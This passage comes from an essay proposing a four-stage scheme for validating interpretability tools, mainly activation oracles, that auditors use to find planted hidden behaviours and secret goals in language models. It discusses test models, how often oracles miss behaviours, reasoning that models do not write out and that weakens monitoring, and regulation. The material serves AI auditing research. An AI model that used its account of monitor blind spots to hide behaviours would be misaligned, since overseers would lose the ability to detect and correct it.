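An interpretability tool needs the same kind of check. The developer can keep a fixed set of test models, clean models and prompts, and rerun the tool on them whenever anything in the system changes. This would have caught the effect that Chen and colleagues saw when they switched graphics processors.

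### Four stages for an interpretability tool

The sequence below is a proposal that no regulator or developer has adopted. It puts the cheap tests first so that a tool with an obvious fault fails before anyone pays for a large audit.

| Stage | Question | Comparison | Pass mark to fix beforehand | What failure means | Strongest sentence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known answers and blanks | Does the tool detect the structure it is meant to detect? | The tool on blanks, and the same questions answered from the text alone | Smallest lead over each comparison, and highest false-alarm rate | The tool can't support the claim, provided the answer was there to find | "The tool detects planted structure of this kind better than the text or chance would explain." |
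| 2. Varied test models | Does it work however the behaviour was planted? | Several training methods and base models, with similar quirk expression rates | Lowest score for the worst method | The claim must shrink to the methods that worked | "The tool found at least x% of these planted behaviours with every training method we tried." |
| 3. Blinded audits | Does it help an auditor reach the right answer? | The same auditors and budget with the best cheap alternative, on planted and clean models | Smallest useful gain in correct findings, and largest rise in false accusations | The readings may be right, but auditors can't yet use them | "Auditors found more planted behaviours with the tool than without it, at this rate of false accusations." |
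| 4. Naturally trained models | Do its findings hold where nobody planted anything? | Predictions and interventions, checked against what a reader of the text alone would expect | Share of findings that independent checks must confirm | Its findings are leads for further work | "On this model, independent checks confirmed x% of the tool's findings." |

None of the four sentences means that a model is safe. Even the last one covers only what the tool reported, not what it missed. The sequence also stops well short of Fryback and Thornbury's fifth level, which would require showing that developers who use the tool release fewer harmful models.

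A pass mark has to include the scoring rule, because the result can depend on the rule. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) gave an oracle yes-or-no questions about whether a model was flattering its user. The oracle nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level. But it leaned less strongly towards "No" when the right answer was "Yes", and its AUROC was 0.83. A tester who chose the scoring rule after seeing both scores could report the same run as a failure or a fair success.

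The right rule also depends on what the auditor wants to claim. When the oracle had to name a model's secret word, it was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then sampled ten answers per item and kept only those on which at least eight agreed. Under this rule the oracle was right 94.3% of the time but answered for only 19.4% of the items, so it named the right word in about 18% of all cases. The strict rule makes a reported finding much more believable but a missing answer much less informative. An auditor who wants to confirm flags therefore needs a different setting from one who wants to clear models, and each setting needs its own test.

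Anthropic has published one safety target in advance, though not for interpretability. In February 2026 it committed to building an automated search for jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic chose the comparison beforehand, but the pass mark depended partly on judgement because the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

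### Activation oracles through the four stages

Activation oracles are a good tool to try this on, because several teams have tested them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides the main known-answer tests. One used versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word wasn't in the text, so the oracle couldn't have got it by reconstructing the prompt. Across four auditing tasks, the paper's best oracles matched or beat every earlier white-box method.

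Results on the blanks were worse. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3 32B word problems with or without a necessary fact, then collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict on both versions. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. These false alarms count against the oracle in any case, but the identical verdicts do so only if the model's activations encoded that a fact was missing, which a probe could check.

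An oracle is also a language model, so it can answer from what it learned in training. Qwen3 models contain information about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but leave it out of their answers. When the researchers asked the oracle about these subjects, its answers sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. A conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check. This check belongs in stage 1 and takes almost no extra work.

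At stage 2, oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on Szablewski's trained models but in only 10.8% with integrated training. A developer with a pass mark of 30% for the worst method would have to stop here or restrict its claim to behaviours planted by the methods that passed.

At stage 3, Sheshadri and colleagues found that oracles were among the strongest white-box tools in AuditBench. In the group of models where white-box tools helped, the agent did better with an oracle than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But scaffolded black-box tools did even better, and the benchmark does not include a false accusation rate.

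For stage 4, Jakkli and colleagues looked for a natural weakness of Qwen3 32B. On some moral dilemmas, the model reliably changes its answer when the user hints at a preference, then justifies the new answer without mentioning the user. The hint gives the tester a reference standard that doesn't depend on the oracle. Given the whole response, the oracle separated 10 swayed answers from 10 unswayed ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on its own training examples, so that figure is too high. Bauer and colleagues attribute near-chance results on this kind of task to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". That tendency can't fully explain the 0.60, because AUROC doesn't depend on where the cutoff between "Yes" and "No" is set. With only 20 examples, however, the 0.60 is very imprecise.

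Oracles did better at detecting interference. When the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader of the text could.

### Where the chain breaks

Each of the four stages tested a different oracle, so the results don't show that any single tool would pass all four. An oracle is normally a copy of the model it reads with an added adapter, and the models differed in size. The secret-word models had 9 billion parameters, the varied test models about 1 billion, the AuditBench models 70 billion and the naturally trained model 32 billion. The scores at stage 2 may be low partly because a 1-billion-parameter model is poor at answering questions of any kind. Nobody has tested a 70-billion-parameter oracle on the same range of training methods. It might do better, or it might face behaviours that are harder to describe.

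A second break concerns the model the oracle was trained on. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model, before anything was planted in it, and then used it on the altered versions. A developer auditing a new commercial model may have no version known to be free of the tendency. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues reproduced this situation with Szablewski's 1-billion-parameter models. They trained one oracle on a model that already preferred Italian food and another on a model that kept mentioning submarines. The Italian-food oracle was consistently worse than the others at finding the preference for Italian food, but the submarine oracle found it about as often as an oracle trained on a clean model. On the submarine models, the results were reversed. Training on an altered model therefore made an oracle worse at finding that model's tendency, but not worse in general.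 The researchers saw a similar drop with the 9-billion-parameter secret-word models.

They explain it, as an intuition rather than a proof, by splitting an activation into parts:

activation = average over all prompts + effect of this prompt + effect of the behaviour.

In training, the right answers depend only on the prompt, so the oracle learns to ignore anything else that is always present, including the behaviour if the model already has it. The experiment is a worst case, because the models showed the behaviour fully before the oracle's training began. If a tendency grew gradually, an oracle from an early checkpoint might detect more of it. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how an oracle performs when it was trained on the model under study.

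The prompts matter too. In the same experiments, no oracle, including the one trained on the clean model, recovered a secret word from prompts unrelated to the guessing game. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding may never give it a prompt that brings the secret into its activations.

### What a clean reading supports

Suppose that an oracle of this kind finds nothing wrong with a new commercial model. An honest audit report could say:

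> We questioned an activation oracle about this model and found no sign of a hidden loyalty. Similar oracles have missed most planted behaviours in some kinds of test model. Nobody has measured how often they miss tendencies that arise in ordinary training. We treat this result as weak evidence, and our decision does not depend on it.

The third sentence should stay until someone does the measuring. The first should give the prompts, the questions and the model on which the oracle was trained. "Weak" is a fair description, because if the oracle would catch only 10.8% of hidden behaviours, a clean reading lowers a 10% suspicion to about 9%, even if the oracle never raises a false alarm.

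A positive finding can be more useful, because an auditor can follow it up. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this with their related tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, as they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They checked the tool's readings by using other interpretability techniques, altering prompts and searching the training data. An audit report can then base its conclusion on such checks and describe the reading as the lead that prompted them.

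### When to repeat the tests

Stages 1 and 2 need repeating for a new model family, since Szablewski and colleagues warn against assuming that a technique validated on one base model works on another. A new training method requires new test models made with that method. If a developer adopts a different kind of preference training, its old results on example conversations are weak evidence about tendencies that the new training might introduce. Stage 3 needs repeating when there is a new auditor, whether a person or an AI agent.

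Even small changes to a tool can matter. Bauer and colleagues altered the standard recipe for oracles one step at a time and scored each version on their own benchmark, where 0 means chance. Better training conversations raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. Increasing the strength at which the oracle receives the activations hardly moved the overall score on its own, but it raised the oracle's score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. A validation report for the old recipe would understate how well the new one performs, and if a change made the tool worse, the old report could overstate its performance.

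For routine updates, the fixed test set can serve as the weekly phantom. If the readings stay within their usual range, the earlier validation still holds for the same kind of model. Otherwise, the developer should go back to stage 1. Training a new oracle takes little compute. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one H100 processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on one of the newer H200s for a 70-billion-parameter model.

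### Keeping the tests from going stale

A fixed set of models is useful for detecting drift, but it is a poor measure of progress because developers learn to do well on it. Suppose that a team tries ten versions of a tool on the same 20 models, and that each version has a true detection rate of 50%. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 67% by luck, and the team will probably report that one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on a related danger in training, "Goodharting", which is the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it.

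AuditBench sets aside six behaviours for tool development, which is a sensible start. A developer should also keep some test models that nobody on the tool's team has seen, use them once for the final score, and then move them to the practice set. The developer should record how many versions of the tool it tried.

It would be better for an outside group to keep the unseen models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Assessors with such access could plant behaviours in copies of a commercial model and give the copies to the company's own auditors. Goodfire sells interpretability technology, and AuditBench used its SAEs, so another assessor should test tools that Goodfire supplies.

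### The case for moving faster

Validating a tool through all four stages on one model could take longer than that model stays in use, and by then auditors would need the tool for the next model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for measuring progress on real problems, and a team that followed this advice might reasonably start at stage 4.

Waiting is also risky, because the alternatives are getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Auditors who rely on what a model writes may therefore miss more in future. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring.

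If a weak tool finds one in ten of the serious problems that every other method misses, and people can check its flags quickly, a developer should use it before it passes stage 3. The stages should therefore limit what auditors claim, but not which tools they try. A tool that has passed no stage can still pick transcripts for people to read, but it shouldn't count as a reason to release a model. Auditors should also know its record, because they could be falsely reassured when it flags nothing, as radiologists were when their software left a tumour unmarked.

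Some of the work is also faster than a clinical trial. Comparing one tool with chat alone on all of AuditBench takes 1,792 audits, in which the agent writes 25,000 tokens each, or about 45 million in total. The audits can run in parallel, so a large developer could finish in days. Building varied test models and confirming findings on natural models may take longer, but a developer short of time could do both at once and publish the gaps.

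### What developers and governments require now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) holds that any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning should need structured safety documentation to continue. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists three methods: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. If a safety case relied on an interpretability readout, the results of the four stages would be the natural evidence for that step.

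California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law in *Trust but Verify* as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and write that the state still needs to strengthen the organisations that do evaluations. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

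Neither the Californian nor the European law sets a pass mark for an interpretability tool. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still partly define the standards that the Commission enforces, and don't have to disclose decisions such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such decisions, which developers would have to disclose but could still make as they saw fit. A tool's pass marks, and the date the developer set them, would obviously belong on the list.
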